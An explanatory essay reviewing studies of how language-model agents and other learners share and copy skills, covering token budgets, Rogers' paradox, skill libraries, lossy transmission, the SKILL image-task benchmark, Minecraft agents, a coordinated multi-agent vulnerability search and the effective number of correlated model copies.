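An agent with frozen weights can still get better at a job by rewriting its skill files, which other agents can then copy. Agents can already go to GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, and download skill files that other agents use. In most cases so far, a developer decided what the learners exchanged and when. Agents that serve different users may have to decide for themselves when copying is worthwhile and whom to copy.

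*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) tested how well language models make these decisions. Each agent earned reward only for its own tasks and was not asked to cooperate. All the agents in a group ran the same model, so they differed only in what they had tried and seen.

### One budget for revising, copying and acting

In each round, an agent first chooses how to learn. It can revise one of its own skills using feedback from its tasks, observe a peer, or skip learning. Observing a peer adds the skill the peer has just used to the agent's library and reveals the reward it earned. The agent then picks any skill in its library and uses it on a task. All of this has to fit within one allowance of B tokens,

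c_plan + c_learn + c_select + c_exec ≤ B

where the four costs are for choosing how to learn, doing the learning, choosing a skill and using it. An agent that reasons for too long about whom to copy may have no tokens left for the task.

The researchers make a matched-cost comparison between a social group, whose agents can observe one another, and a solo group, whose agents cannot. Let J(C) be the average expected reward of the skills a group is using once it has spent C tokens in total. The social advantage at equal cost is then

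ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C)

The resources used to find a skill are counted once, for the agent that found it. For an agent that copies the skill, only the resources used to acquire and use it are counted.

Reward per token is a weaker measure, as Jha and colleagues show with the example of two students. One studies alone and scores 80% after five hours and 82% after ten. The other learns from a friend, also scores 80% after five hours, and stops. The second student's score per hour is almost twice as high, but only because she stopped when further study would have added little.

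### A choice among 25 options

In the first experiment, which involved no writing, ten agents played a bandit game for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent picked one of 25 options and received a payoff that varied randomly around that option's fixed average. Before picking, it could look at one peer's previous pick and payoff. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round and earned nothing if it ran out before picking.

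The average payoffs came from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which produces many poor options and a few very good ones. The best of *k* such options has an expected payoff of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

so the second option an agent explores raises the expected best by 0.5, the tenth by 0.1 and the last by 0.04. Search has diminishing returns here, but stopping early is still costly. An agent that settles for the best of five options gives up about 1.5 per round on average compared with the best of all 25.

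Jha and colleagues first checked that observing peers could help, using the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. UCB adds a bonus to each option's average payoff so far and picks the option with the highest total. In its standard form the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where *t* is the number of picks so far and *n* is how many of them went to that option. After 50 picks, an option tried twice gets a bonus of 2.0 and one tried 20 times gets 0.6, so the algorithm keeps returning to options it has rarely tried. The social version applies the same rule to sources of information, treating the agent itself and each peer as options. Over the 100 rounds, it earned 25.7 more reward per agent than the solo version. Most of the gain came from finding good options sooner, much as Tan's hunters learned faster when they shared records of their chases.

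Language models did not clearly benefit. The table gives the difference between social and solo groups, with standard errors for the first row.

| Social minus solo | Qwen3-14B | Ministral-3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per round at equal cost | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +0.37 ± 0.34 | −1.24 ± 0.45 |
| Total reward over 100 rounds | +1.5% | +4.0% | −20.7% |
| Reward per token | −30% | −42% | −52% |

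After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences at equal cost was statistically significant, and of the three drops in reward per token, only the one for GPT-OSS-20B was significant. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much reward as their solo groups but used more tokens.

The experiment used eight random sets of payoffs, too few to rule out a modest gain. By the researchers' own formula, the test would reliably detect a gain for Qwen's social agents only if they earned about 65 more in total, two and a half times what the algorithm gained. The results for Qwen and Ministral are therefore compatible with both no benefit and a benefit as large as the algorithm's.

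The agents generally copied good options. For GPT-OSS-20B, the copied option had a higher average payoff than the best one the copying agent had found alone in 93.2% of the cases where it had found any. This may be partly because the copying agents had searched little themselves. But once agents could see a good option, they converged on it and stopped trying the rest, which reduced what the group would find later. GPT-OSS-20B's social groups soon used far fewer distinct options than its solo groups.

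Qwen's agents also ran out of tokens. They completed a pick in 81% of rounds when they could observe peers and 98% when they could not.

Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems, applying each change to solo and social groups alike. Reserving half of each round's tokens for the pick raised the completion rate of Qwen's social agents by 19.5 percentage points. In a separate test of forced search, they blocked observation in a random 15% of each agent's rounds and made the agent try an option it had neither picked nor seen. This increased the variety of options that GPT-OSS-20B's social agents used. But neither change made social groups reliably better than solo groups that had received the same treatment. Forced search raised rewards by 1.03 per round for Ministral's solo agents and 0.33 for its social ones. It also lowered their completion rates, by 4 percentage points for the solo agents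 and 12 for the social ones.

In a further test, agents scheduled jobs using eight ready-made skill files. Groups whose agents could copy one another's files did better when copying was the only way to get a better file, but they lost most of that advantage when every agent could acquire any of the eight on its own. Sharing had spread the good files without making the group better at finding them.

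### Why a population of copiers stops discovering

The anthropologist Rogers described this conflict between the individual's interest and the group's in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). He imagined a species whose environment has two possible states, each of which suits a different behaviour. Some animals find out for themselves which behaviour suits the current environment, which reduces their fitness. Others copy a random member of the previous generation. Between generations, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which the old behaviour is no better than a guess.

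Let the right behaviour be worth 1 more than a guess and let learning it individually cost *c*, so that an individual learner gains 1 − c. Suppose copying is free and a share *p* of the population copies. The behaviour a copier picks up may have passed through several copiers since somebody last learned it from the environment. The probability that this happened τ generations ago is pᵗ⁻¹(1 − p) with *t* = τ, and the probability that no disturbance has occurred since is (1 − u)ᵗ. Adding up over all possible ages gives a copier's average gain,

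(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

The table works this out for a cost of 0.5 and a 10% chance of disturbance.

| Share of the population that copies | Copier's gain | Individual learner's gain | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 89% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

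The population does best when about 60% copy. But at that point a copier still gains more than an individual learner, so natural selection favours copiers until they make up 89%. By then the average is back to 0.50, the same as if nobody had ever copied. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) applies the same reasoning to people who can learn from an AI system.

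Simulations in *The forces at hand* (2026) reproduce both parts of the result. Individuals that paid more attention to others had higher fitness than their neighbours, but average fitness was about the same (19.8) in populations with no social attention and in those with a great deal. It fell to 16.8 when everyone relied completely on others, because nobody was supplying new information.

Rogers's argument depends on a changing environment. If *u* is zero, copiers get the full benefit of 1 under the formula as long as anyone learns individually, because a behaviour that was right once stays right. Payoffs in Jha and colleagues' main game never changed, so the agents lost out by missing better options that nobody had looked for, not by copying outdated information. Outdated information may have mattered in another version of the game, which had an unlimited number of options. In that version,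 observing peers raised GPT-OSS-20B's reward by about 0.8 per round when payoffs were fixed, though with a standard error of 0.5. The gain almost disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds.

Imperfect copying can also lose knowledge. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured this in a series of simple language models, each trained on text that its predecessor had generated. After 12 generations, the text had lost four fifths of its rare words, although the world it described had not changed. When 30% of each generation's training text was fresh human writing, about three quarters of the rare words remained.

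There are ways around Rogers's result. Le describes critical learners, who copy a behaviour, check whether it works and learn for themselves if it doesn't. This benefits the population because each check adds new information about the world. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) simulated learners that could consult several AI systems. Without guidance, the learners did about as well as a population of individual learners, but directing each one to a suitable system greatly improved the group's performance.

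### Skill files that agents can revise

In Jha and colleagues' second experiment, agents could improve what they copied. Groups of five agents learned for 49 rounds on IFBench, a test in which each answer must meet several constraints that a program can check. They revised their skill files with OpenEvolve, which uses a language model to propose changes and then scores the new version on 100 training examples. An agent could also spend a round evaluating a skill it already had, so it could check what it had copied. The researchers ran six groups in each condition and tested the skills on 200 other examples, counting an answer as correct only if it met every constraint.

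All the agents trained on the same 100 examples, so seeing a peer's skill gave an agent the results of that peer's search but no experience with new tasks. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the social groups were than the solo groups.

| Social minus solo | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average over learning | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| At the end | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
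| At equal cost | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |

GLM's social groups found useful skills sooner, but the solo groups had nearly caught up by the end. In earlier tests with a single agent, revising skills raised each model's accuracy by only about six points, so an average lead of 1.3 points is a fair share of the possible gain. At equal cost, neither model's social groups had a statistically significant advantage.

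GPT-OSS-120B used a third fewer learning tokens when it could observe peers, and its accuracy was similar. Its agents observed in 36% of rounds, often instead of revising a skill themselves. Part of the reduction comes from the experiment's rules, which required every new revision to be scored on the 100 training examples but let an agent copy a peer's score along with its file.

Agents built on one another's work. Of the final skills in GPT-OSS-120B's social groups, 83% had been revised by one agent, copied by another and then revised again. For GLM, the figure was 57%. But copying did not increase the number of revisions a skill accumulated. The final skills had gone through an average of 3.5 revisions in GPT-OSS-120B's social groups and 3.7 in its solo groups, and about 5.6 in both kinds of GLM group.

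Copying also reduced the number of early revisions from which the final skills descended. By the end, all five skills in a GPT-OSS-120B social group came from a single early revision of the original file, so if that revision took the group in a poor direction, no agent was left exploring another. A solo group kept 4.8 separate lines of descent. GLM's social groups kept 2.3 lines and its solo groups kept five.

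GLM observed in only 8% of rounds, mostly early ones, which suggested that copying early might work better. Jha and colleagues tested this by giving every agent exactly four observations. Agents that had one observation in each quarter of the run finished 2.4 points above those that had all four in the first ten rounds, and 3.0 points above the solo groups. Waiting gave peers time to produce something worth copying, and 96% of the files that GLM's agents copied differed from the shared original when observations were spread out, compared with 79% when they came early. Spreading out observations produced the experiment's most encouraging result for sharing, but the comparison with solo groups did not hold spending equal, and the advantage of spacing was not significant for GPT-OSS-120B.

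Agents also seem to have been poor at choosing whom to copy. Both models mostly observed the peers listed first, whose scores were not clearly better. The researchers never shuffled the list, so they cannot tell whether its order caused the preference.

Simple rules did fairly well in comparison. One version used UCB to decide in each round whether to revise or to copy a particular peer, and another decided at random. Both used 76 to 78% fewer learning tokens than solo agents whose skills OpenEvolve managed throughout, and came within about one point of their accuracy. With equal numbers of learning tokens, GLM scored 1.6 points higher with random copying than solo, a statistically significant difference without correction for multiple comparisons. Choosing peers by UCB had no clear advantage over choosing at random. Copying had made the peers so similar that their training scores typically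 differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, which gave UCB little basis for choosing among them.

### When a skill library fills up

Returns also diminish within a single agent's library, because fewer unfamiliar tasks remain for each new skill to help with. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with five basic skills, such as searching the web. When it fails at a task, the agent identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites it, or writes a new skill if the old one has failed too often. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, does not change.

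The researchers tested the agent on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions written by experts. On 788 training questions, its accuracy rose from 30.8% in the initial round to 54.5% after three more, with smaller gains each time. By then, the library had grown to 235 skills. According to Zhou and colleagues, the gains shrank because early rounds add skills the agent lacked and repair the worst faults, while later rounds add skills close to existing ones.

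Such a library quickly becomes hard to improve. If tasks differ along *d* independent dimensions and the skills are spread evenly, halving the typical distance from a new task to the nearest skill takes 2ᵈ times as many skills. With only three dimensions, the library would have to grow from 235 skills to 1,880.

But the training scores don't show that coverage caused the slowdown, because in the later rounds the agent was retrying questions it had already attempted. If every retry of a failed question had the same 13% chance of success, accuracy would also rise from 30.8% to 54.5% in three rounds, with gains of 9.0, 7.8 and 6.8 points. The gains would shrink even if the library never filled up, because fewer failed questions would remain after each round.

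Results on new questions are better evidence that the skills were useful. The agent answered 38.7% of 342 held-out questions correctly, compared with 17.9% for a version that could retrieve skills but not rewrite or add them. A skill refined on one biology question often helped with another. On GAIA, a benchmark of varied practical questions for AI assistants, the agent reached 91.6% accuracy in training but 66.0% on held-out questions, where the restricted version scored 52.3%. During testing, the agent never used most of the skills it had refined in training, because no test question was similar enough.

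A skill also adds nothing if the agent can't find it. In a separate test, the researchers' retrieval system ranked the right skill first for 60% of 140 artificial requests and among the top ten for 90%. Copying every file that other agents produce makes this search harder, so an additional file could make the agent perform worse even if the file's instructions are correct.

### What text can carry

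Patel doubts that written notes could ever replace learning in a model's weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone for the first time and writes down what she learned. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes before trying, adds to them and passes them on. Patel argues that no sequence of notes would let a later student play well on the first attempt, because the experience has to accumulate in somebody's brain. He expects the same to be true of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

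The example is persuasive about the saxophone, which requires trained fingers and breath as well as knowledge, but it is less clear how much of an office job is like playing one. A language model already has many general abilities when it opens a skill file, so the file may only need to specify which ones to use and in what order. The skills in *Memento-Skills* also include programs, which an agent can run without mastering the procedure. Still, scores on engineering questions levelled off at 42% in training while those on humanities questions reached 67%, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that written skills alone may cover some fields poorly.

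If text carries only part of what an agent has learned, transmitting slightly more of it can have a large effect over many exchanges. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, studied this with a mathematical model of people and animals. A chain of learners estimates the probabilities of three outcomes (in truth 70%, 20% and 10%). Each learner sees one outcome, updates its belief and passes the belief on through a channel that transmits a limited number of bits. The next learner starts from whatever it receives.

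A belief consists of three counts, which record how often each outcome seems to have occurred. The model caps each count a learner can receive at 20, so about 13 bits would be enough to identify any belief exactly. After 20 generations, the results depended on the channel as follows.

- Below about 7 bits, later learners did worse than the first and never recovered. Two or three bits were worse than none.
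- Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, learners often got worse for a few generations and then improved, but many chains levelled off.
- Above 10 bits, knowledge kept accumulating almost as fast as with perfect communication. Most of the benefit had arrived by 9 bits.

In the steep part of the curve, a fraction of a bit separated chains that kept improving from chains that stalled.

Poor communication does harm because the receiver treats a vague message as real evidence. With no capacity, the channel usually delivers counts of 4, 4 and 4 whatever the sender believed. A learner who sees the most common outcome once after receiving those counts raises its estimate for that outcome to 5 in 13, or 38%. Starting from counts of 1, 1 and 1, which represent no evidence, it would have reached 50%, closer to the true 70%. A skill file that presents a wrong rule as certain could hold back its readers in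 the same way. Learning from successful members of the previous generation made up for some of the lost capacity, so choosing good sources matters more when the notes are poor.

The number of bits needed before learning improves sharply depends on the task, and these figures can't be used to decide how long a skill file should be. Even a short file can hold thousands of bits. Learning in the model depends on how much of the sender's belief carries over to the receiver. A long file can carry over little if its writer could not put the lesson into words or its reader cannot act on it, and Patel's saxophone notes would be an extreme case of this.

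Prystawski and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any chain of this kind. If there are M equally likely answers, the probability that the chain ends with the wrong one is at least

1 − (I + 1) / log₂M

where *I* is the smaller of two quantities, both in bits. One is the total information that learners passed along the chain. The other is what the first learner knew at the start plus what each new observation added to the knowledge already in the chain. With 1,024 possible answers and *I* equal to 4 bits, the chain will be wrong at least half the time. Better notes help only until observations become the tighter limit. Agents that revise their files against the same 100 examples could therefore stop improving even if every file conveyed everything its writer knew.

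## Agents that learn different tasks before sharing

The agents in Jha and colleagues' skill-file experiment all revised their files against the same 100 examples, so they had little new to share. Sharing should work best when no two agents learn the same thing. Suppose ten agents each know a different ten of the 100 skills in the earlier example. An agent gains ten skills from each of its nine peers, with no decline from one peer to the next, and then has all 100 and gains nothing more. Taking in each skill still requires effort, though, and when the agent faces a new problem it has to work out which of its 100 skills to use.

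### SKILL and its 102 image tasks

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this case, which they call SKILL, in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*. They collected 102 image recognition tasks, such as identifying flower species, reading chest X-rays and distinguishing car models. The tasks contain 5,033 classes and about two million training images. Each agent learns at least one task and sends what it learned to all the others, so every agent can then do all 102 tasks.

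Every agent starts with the same network, which has about 23 million weights and has already been trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs. These weights stay frozen. The network turns any picture into 2,048 numbers that describe the picture's content. To learn a task, an agent trains a small module called a head, which has 2,048 weights for each class. For each class, the head multiplies the picture's numbers by that class's weights and adds up the products. It then picks the class with the highest total. An agent can also train one extra constant for each unit of the frozen network, which helps with unusual pictures such as medical scans.

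A receiver stores each head separately, so skills don't weaken as they would if the agents blended them into one set of weights. But a new picture comes without a task label, and the wrong head will give a wrong answer. The sender therefore also summarises its training pictures as 25 clusters in the 2,048-dimensional space, each with a centre and a spread in every dimension. The receiver finds the cluster, across all tasks, that most probably produced the new picture and loads the head for that cluster's task.

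In another version, the sender passes on five sample pictures per class instead of the clusters. The receiver computes the average position of each class and assigns a new picture to the task whose class average is nearest. It measures nearness by the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where pictures vary a lot.

With clusters, an agent sends an average of 813 kilobytes per task, about half for the head and half for the clusters. An agent that has learned one task receives about 82 megabytes from the other 101, less than the 92 megabytes needed to send the whole network once. Ge and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the version with sample pictures. They report less than two megabytes per task in one place, but their total for all tasks implies about 67.

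The table shows the average accuracy over the 102 tasks.

| What the agents train | Task known | Task recognised from clusters | Task recognised from sample pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 77.9% | 67.4% | 68.9% |
| Heads and extra constants | 81.6% | 70.6% | 72.1% |

The extra constants add about three points, but training them takes roughly 90 times as much computation because the agent has to calculate gradients through the whole frozen network.

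For comparison, Ge and colleagues trained single networks on the 102 tasks in sequence, using eight existing methods to prevent forgetting. A method that penalises changes to weights that matter for old tasks reached 8.9% accuracy, and one that keeps retraining on ten stored pictures per class reached 35.3%. The best of the eight reached 56.2%, although the researchers gave it each picture's task label.

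These comparisons show that separate heads prevent forgetting, but they don't show that sharing improves accuracy. One agent that learned all 102 tasks one after another would end up with the same heads and the same 72.1% accuracy. As with Tan's hunters, sharing gets the agents to the same level sooner.

### How much time sharing saved

USC Viterbi, the engineering school where most of the researchers worked, reported that 102 agents learning one task each were 101.5 times as fast as a single agent, after allowing for communication. The speed-up is nearly proportional to the number of agents because each agent only has to store what the others send. Ge and colleagues count each byte communicated as 1,000 arithmetic operations, so a slower connection would reduce the speed-up.

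Their calculations also divide the work evenly among the agents, although the tasks vary in size. The smallest has 112 training pictures and the largest about 54,000, compared with an average of 20,000. If training time is proportional to the number of pictures, the agents with the largest tasks take 2.7 times the average, and the other agents have to wait for those agents' heads. The group would then master all 102 tasks about 38 times sooner than one agent, not 101.5 times. Around 40 agents could finish almost as quickly if some of them took several small tasks each, so most of the remaining 60 would save no time unless a developer split the largest tasks.

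### Telling similar tasks apart

An agent with one task always assigns pictures to the right task, since it has only one to choose from. With 102 tasks, it picks the right one 84.9% of the time using clusters and 87.1% using sample pictures. Agents lose accuracy as they collect more tasks only because of these mistakes, since adding more heads doesn't change how well each one works.

Ge and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for clusters. It starts at 95.2% and falls by 0.12 percentage points with each task. The line makes it possible to estimate the marginal value of a task, even though no two tasks are the same. Multiplying the number of tasks T by the share of pictures that reach the right head gives

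T × (0.952 − 0.0012 × T)

Each of the first few tasks adds about 0.95 to this total. The 102nd adds only 0.71, because some pictures that would have gone to other heads now go to the new one. If this linear trend continued, new tasks would add nothing after about the 400th.

Ge and colleagues think 500 tasks are realistic with the present design. But if the line is extended to 500, only 35% of pictures would reach the right head, and the total would be no higher than with 300 tasks. The true decline may well flatten before then, and using more clusters per task might slow it, but the measurements up to 102 tasks don't support going to 500.

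Mistakes are most common when tasks resemble each other. In a small task on characters from the cartoon *Dragon Ball*, the clusters sent 11 of the 18 test pictures to the head for another cartoon, *One Piece*. In a task on identifying historical buildings in Malacca, an agent recognises all 18 test pictures with the correct head, but the clusters sent only seven of them to that head. Sample pictures worked much better in both cases, probably because they let the receiver compare individual characters or buildings, whereas the clusters mostly capture the overall look of a task.

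Similarity between tasks can also help an agent learn. When a new task combined classes from two old ones, Ge and colleagues started training from the old weights for those classes. Accuracy peaked after one or two passes through the data, while training from random weights took up to 30 passes and ended slightly lower. Using weights from related classes also helped, especially when data were scarce. With three pictures per class, it raised accuracy at recognising indoor scenes from 52% to 71%. With all the training pictures, it raised accuracy from 86% to 89%.

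An agent can only borrow weights that another agent has already learned. If all 102 agents start at the same moment with one task each, none of them has anything to borrow. To make borrowing possible, a developer would have to have some agents learn later, which would give up part of the speed-up.

### The cost of absorbing a skill

Filing away a head costs almost nothing, but most other kinds of sharing require more of the receiver. The following calculation illustrates how much this matters and does not describe any measured system. Suppose N agents divide T tasks equally. Learning a task costs 1, and absorbing a task that someone else has learned costs *s*. Before it can do everything, each agent must spend

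T/N + s(T − T/N)

A single agent would spend T, so sharing speeds up learning by a factor of

N / (1 + s(N − 1))

With 102 tasks and 102 agents, the speed-up is 102 if absorbing what another agent learned takes no time. If absorbing a task takes a hundredth as long as learning it, the speed-up falls to about 51, because the 101 received tasks together take about as long as the one the agent learned for itself. If s is the time to absorb a task divided by the time to learn it, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s, however many agents there are. This is the same formula as Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the benefit of more processors.

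| Agents | s = 0.00005 | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 102 | 101.5 | 51 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 952 | 91 | 9.9 |
| No limit on agents | 20,000 | 100 | 10 |

The first column of speed-ups uses the value of *s* implied by USC Viterbi's figure of 101.5. A receiver that has to train on another agent's rollouts would probably be nearer the last column, where ten agents get more than half of the maximum speed-up, so increasing the number to 1,000 less than doubles the speed-up.

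Returns diminish even though every agent contributes something entirely new. Adding agents reduces how much each one has to learn, but hardly changes how much each one has to absorb from the others. Absorbing soon takes up most of the group's total effort. If 1,000 agents learn one task each and *s* is 0.01, learning takes 1,000 units and absorbing one another's tasks takes 9,990.

An agent may not need to absorb most of the other 999 skills. If it will only ever need 20, it could absorb those with 0.2 units instead of using ten to absorb them all. It would have to know which 20 it needed, or be able to fetch a skill when needed.

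### A research programme for collective learning

Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, propose groups of agents that could make such requests. Their coauthors include Ge and Laurent Itti, who led the work on SKILL. The agents would run on local devices, keep learning throughout their lives, and exchange knowledge without a central server. The group should learn many tasks faster than one agent could, keep adapting as conditions change, and hold a variety of solutions. If some agents failed, the group would lose only part of what it knows, and new agents could learn the rest from those still running. An agent could also learn about a danger from a peer without experiencing it.

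Each agent would have to combine what it learns from its own data with what it receives from its peers, and use both to learn new tasks faster. It would also need to ask for or send specific pieces of knowledge and organise these exchanges. In one example, an agent starts a task that a peer has partly learned and continues from the level the peer reached. If the peer has mastered the task, the agent uses the peer's solution. Two agents learning the same task at the same time exchange knowledge as they go.

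Soltoggio and colleagues leave open what agents should share and when, but say the answer should serve both fast learning and long-term performance. These aims can conflict, as they did for the agents in Jha and colleagues' study that copied too early. Another open question is how one agent among millions could tell which of a million learned tasks are relevant to it. Soltoggio and colleagues think measuring the similarity between tasks will be crucial, because knowledge of one task helps with another only if the two are related. SKILL avoided these questions by having every agent send everything to all the others as soon as it had learned a task.

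They propose to measure success by how much better *n* agents perform than one after a given time, and how much sooner the group reaches a given level. Neither measure adjusts for the difference in total resources between the group and the single agent.

### Merging what agents learn in Minecraft

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of three language-model agents that share what they learn with groups of three that do not. The agents play Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials, making tools and exploring. All three agents in a group run the same model, but each has a different personality description that affects how it explores. They play in separate copies of the same landscape for 30 game days, choose their own goals and act by writing short programs.

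At the end of each day, every agent divides what it learned into private memories, such as where it left a chest, and lessons that could help others. It also saves programs that worked. The other agents can run these programs from the next morning, but only the agent that wrote a program may change it. Another instance of the language model merges the written lessons into a shared collection every two days.

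A program looks for entries with similar meanings, and the model decides whether they are duplicates. If they are, it keeps the clearest version and adds useful details from the others. When several agents have reached the same conclusion independently, the model notes this in the entry. It also accepts claims from a single agent, so that others can confirm them later.

When two lessons contradict each other, the prompt instructs the model to consider first whether both might be right under different conditions. For example, if one agent found that a method works by day and another found that it fails at night, the model should write a single entry that covers both. If one claim is wrong, the model should correct it. Nothing in the system checks that the model follows these instructions. Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence if they run the same model and tend to make the same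 errors.

The table compares ten groups, or 30 agents, in each condition. Players need diamond tools to get obsidian, a rock that forms where water meets lava. They use obsidian to build a gateway to a dangerous region called the Nether.

| Condition | Agents with diamond tools | Agents with obsidian | Agents that entered the Nether | Average deaths per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing, with merged lessons | 24 | 6 | 4 | 16.2 |
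| Sharing, with unmerged lessons | 14 | 0 | 0 | 17.6 |
| No sharing | 21 | 2 | 1 | 17.4 |
| No lasting knowledge | 16 | 0 | 0 | 27.9 |

Three times as many agents obtained obsidian in the groups that shared, but the counts are small, and results from agents in the same group are not independent. At least one agent obtained obsidian in four of the ten groups that shared and two of the ten that did not. If sharing had no effect, a gap at least this large in favour of sharing would still occur by chance about 30% of the time. The groups that shared made only 9% more calls to the language model.

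Most of the reduction in deaths came from agents keeping their own knowledge from day to day. Agents that kept no knowledge died 27.9 times on average, while agents with private notes and programs died 17.4 times. Sharing reduced the average by another 1.2, well within the variation between groups.

The agents used what they received. By day 30, each could run about 133 programs, including 44 it had written itself, and 62% of program calls were to programs written by other agents. Borrowed programs produced errors slightly less often than an agent's own (5.6% of calls compared with 6.9%), although a program can run without an error and still not do what the agent wanted.

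Agents that received unmerged lessons did worse at reaching these milestones than agents that shared nothing. They borrowed programs almost as often as the agents with merged lessons, so the written lessons probably explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that repeated reports of the same failure took up space that could have held advice on avoiding it. Two agents had complete instructions for making obsidian, followed them for days and still failed. As with a crowded skill library, adding another agent's contribution can make performance worse even if everything in it is true. Merging takes extra computation, but it limits how much each agent has to read.

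Larger groups did no better when Yuan and colleagues ran one group each of three, five and eight agents with a weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash. After 30 days, the groups had reached similar numbers of milestones, and the differences between groups were smaller than those between agents in the same group. A single run of each size cannot rule out a moderate benefit. But the agents all started in the same landscape and needed the same early skills, so a fourth or eighth agent probably repeated much of what the others had learned. None of these agents obtained obsidian, though in another run, one agent in a group of three obtained it on day 54 of 60. Obtaining obsidian takes a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, and adding agents that all start from the beginning does little to shorten it.

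Later agents can start further along if they receive what an earlier group learned. The researchers gave nine new agents, also running GLM-5.3-Flash, the lessons and programs from a group that had used a different model. Seven of them found diamonds and one obtained obsidian within 30 days. Of nine agents that started with nothing, three found diamonds and none obtained obsidian.

### Dividing up a search

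Agents with the same abilities and the same assignment can still learn different things if they agree on who will look where. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave 45 agents running its Claude Mythos Preview model identical instructions to look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Anthropic compared them with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

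| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

The coordinating agents could search anywhere in the 15 projects, while Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on each project's core code. The coordinating agents seem to have been three times as efficient, but roughly half of the 266 vulnerabilities they found lay outside the core. Counting only those inside it, they used about 200,000 tokens per vulnerability, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' result. The remaining difference favours coordination, especially as the coordinating agents' 27 million tokens include those spent outside the core. However, the independent agents found only 21 vulnerabilities, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

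The results inside the core are similar, probably because the agents did not depend on one another's work. One agent's finding does not help another examine a different file much faster, so 45 agents working together find about as much per token as 45 working alone, provided they don't search the same places. Much of the apparent advantage of coordination therefore came from the freedom to search more widely, which Anthropic could also have given to independent agents.

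The two groups found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so together they found 275. The coordinating agents found about 133 vulnerabilities in the same code but missed nine of the independent agents' 21. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two rounds of trapping. The same method suggests that the core contained about 230 vulnerabilities (133 × 21 / 12) that such agents could find. The true number is probably higher, because both groups are likely to find the easy ones. Many therefore remained, which fits Anthropic's observation that the coordinating agents kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate.

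Coordination also let the agents divide the work in ways nobody had planned. They built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability and concentrated on where they expected to find the most. Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually do better than uncoordinated search. To test this, it could give 45 agents the same freedom to search and the same 27 million tokens, but no forum.

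## When learners become too alike

Anthropic's 45 agents divided a search among themselves, but copies of one model don't always do this. They may all try the same thing because they have the same weights, or because they have read one another's work and settled on one approach. These causes need different remedies, since keeping identical copies apart doesn't remove the similarity that comes from their weights, and using different models helps little if they settle on one approach as soon as they share their work.

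### Copies that start alike

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), Patel asked Ilya Sutskever what a company would gain by making copies of him. Many accounts of rapid AI progress imagine a million copies of a researcher like Sutskever on a server, all coming up with different ideas. Sutskever expected diminishing returns. He said a research team needs people who think differently, and he wasn't sure how much literal copies would add. He thinks today's models are alike because every company pre-trains on the same data, and that they begin to differ only later, when each company does its own reinforcement learning.

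The effective number of copies puts this idea into a formula. It is the number of fully independent copies that would give as much information as a group whose errors are correlated. Suppose *n* copies estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and any two copies' errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Each error then has a part that all the copies have in common, with variance rσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging leaves the common part untouched and divides the variance of the private part by *n*, so the average has variance

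rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

The average of *m* independent copies would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which can never exceed 1/r, however large *n* becomes.

| Correlation *r* | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 30 copies | No limit on copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.96 | 4.63 | 8.47 | 18.99 | 50 |
| 0.35 | 1.48 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 2.69 | 2.86 |
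| 0.56 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.66 | 1.74 | 1.79 |
| 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

With *r* at 0.56, the second copy adds 0.28 of an independent copy and the third adds 0.13. All the copies after the tenth combined add only 0.13.

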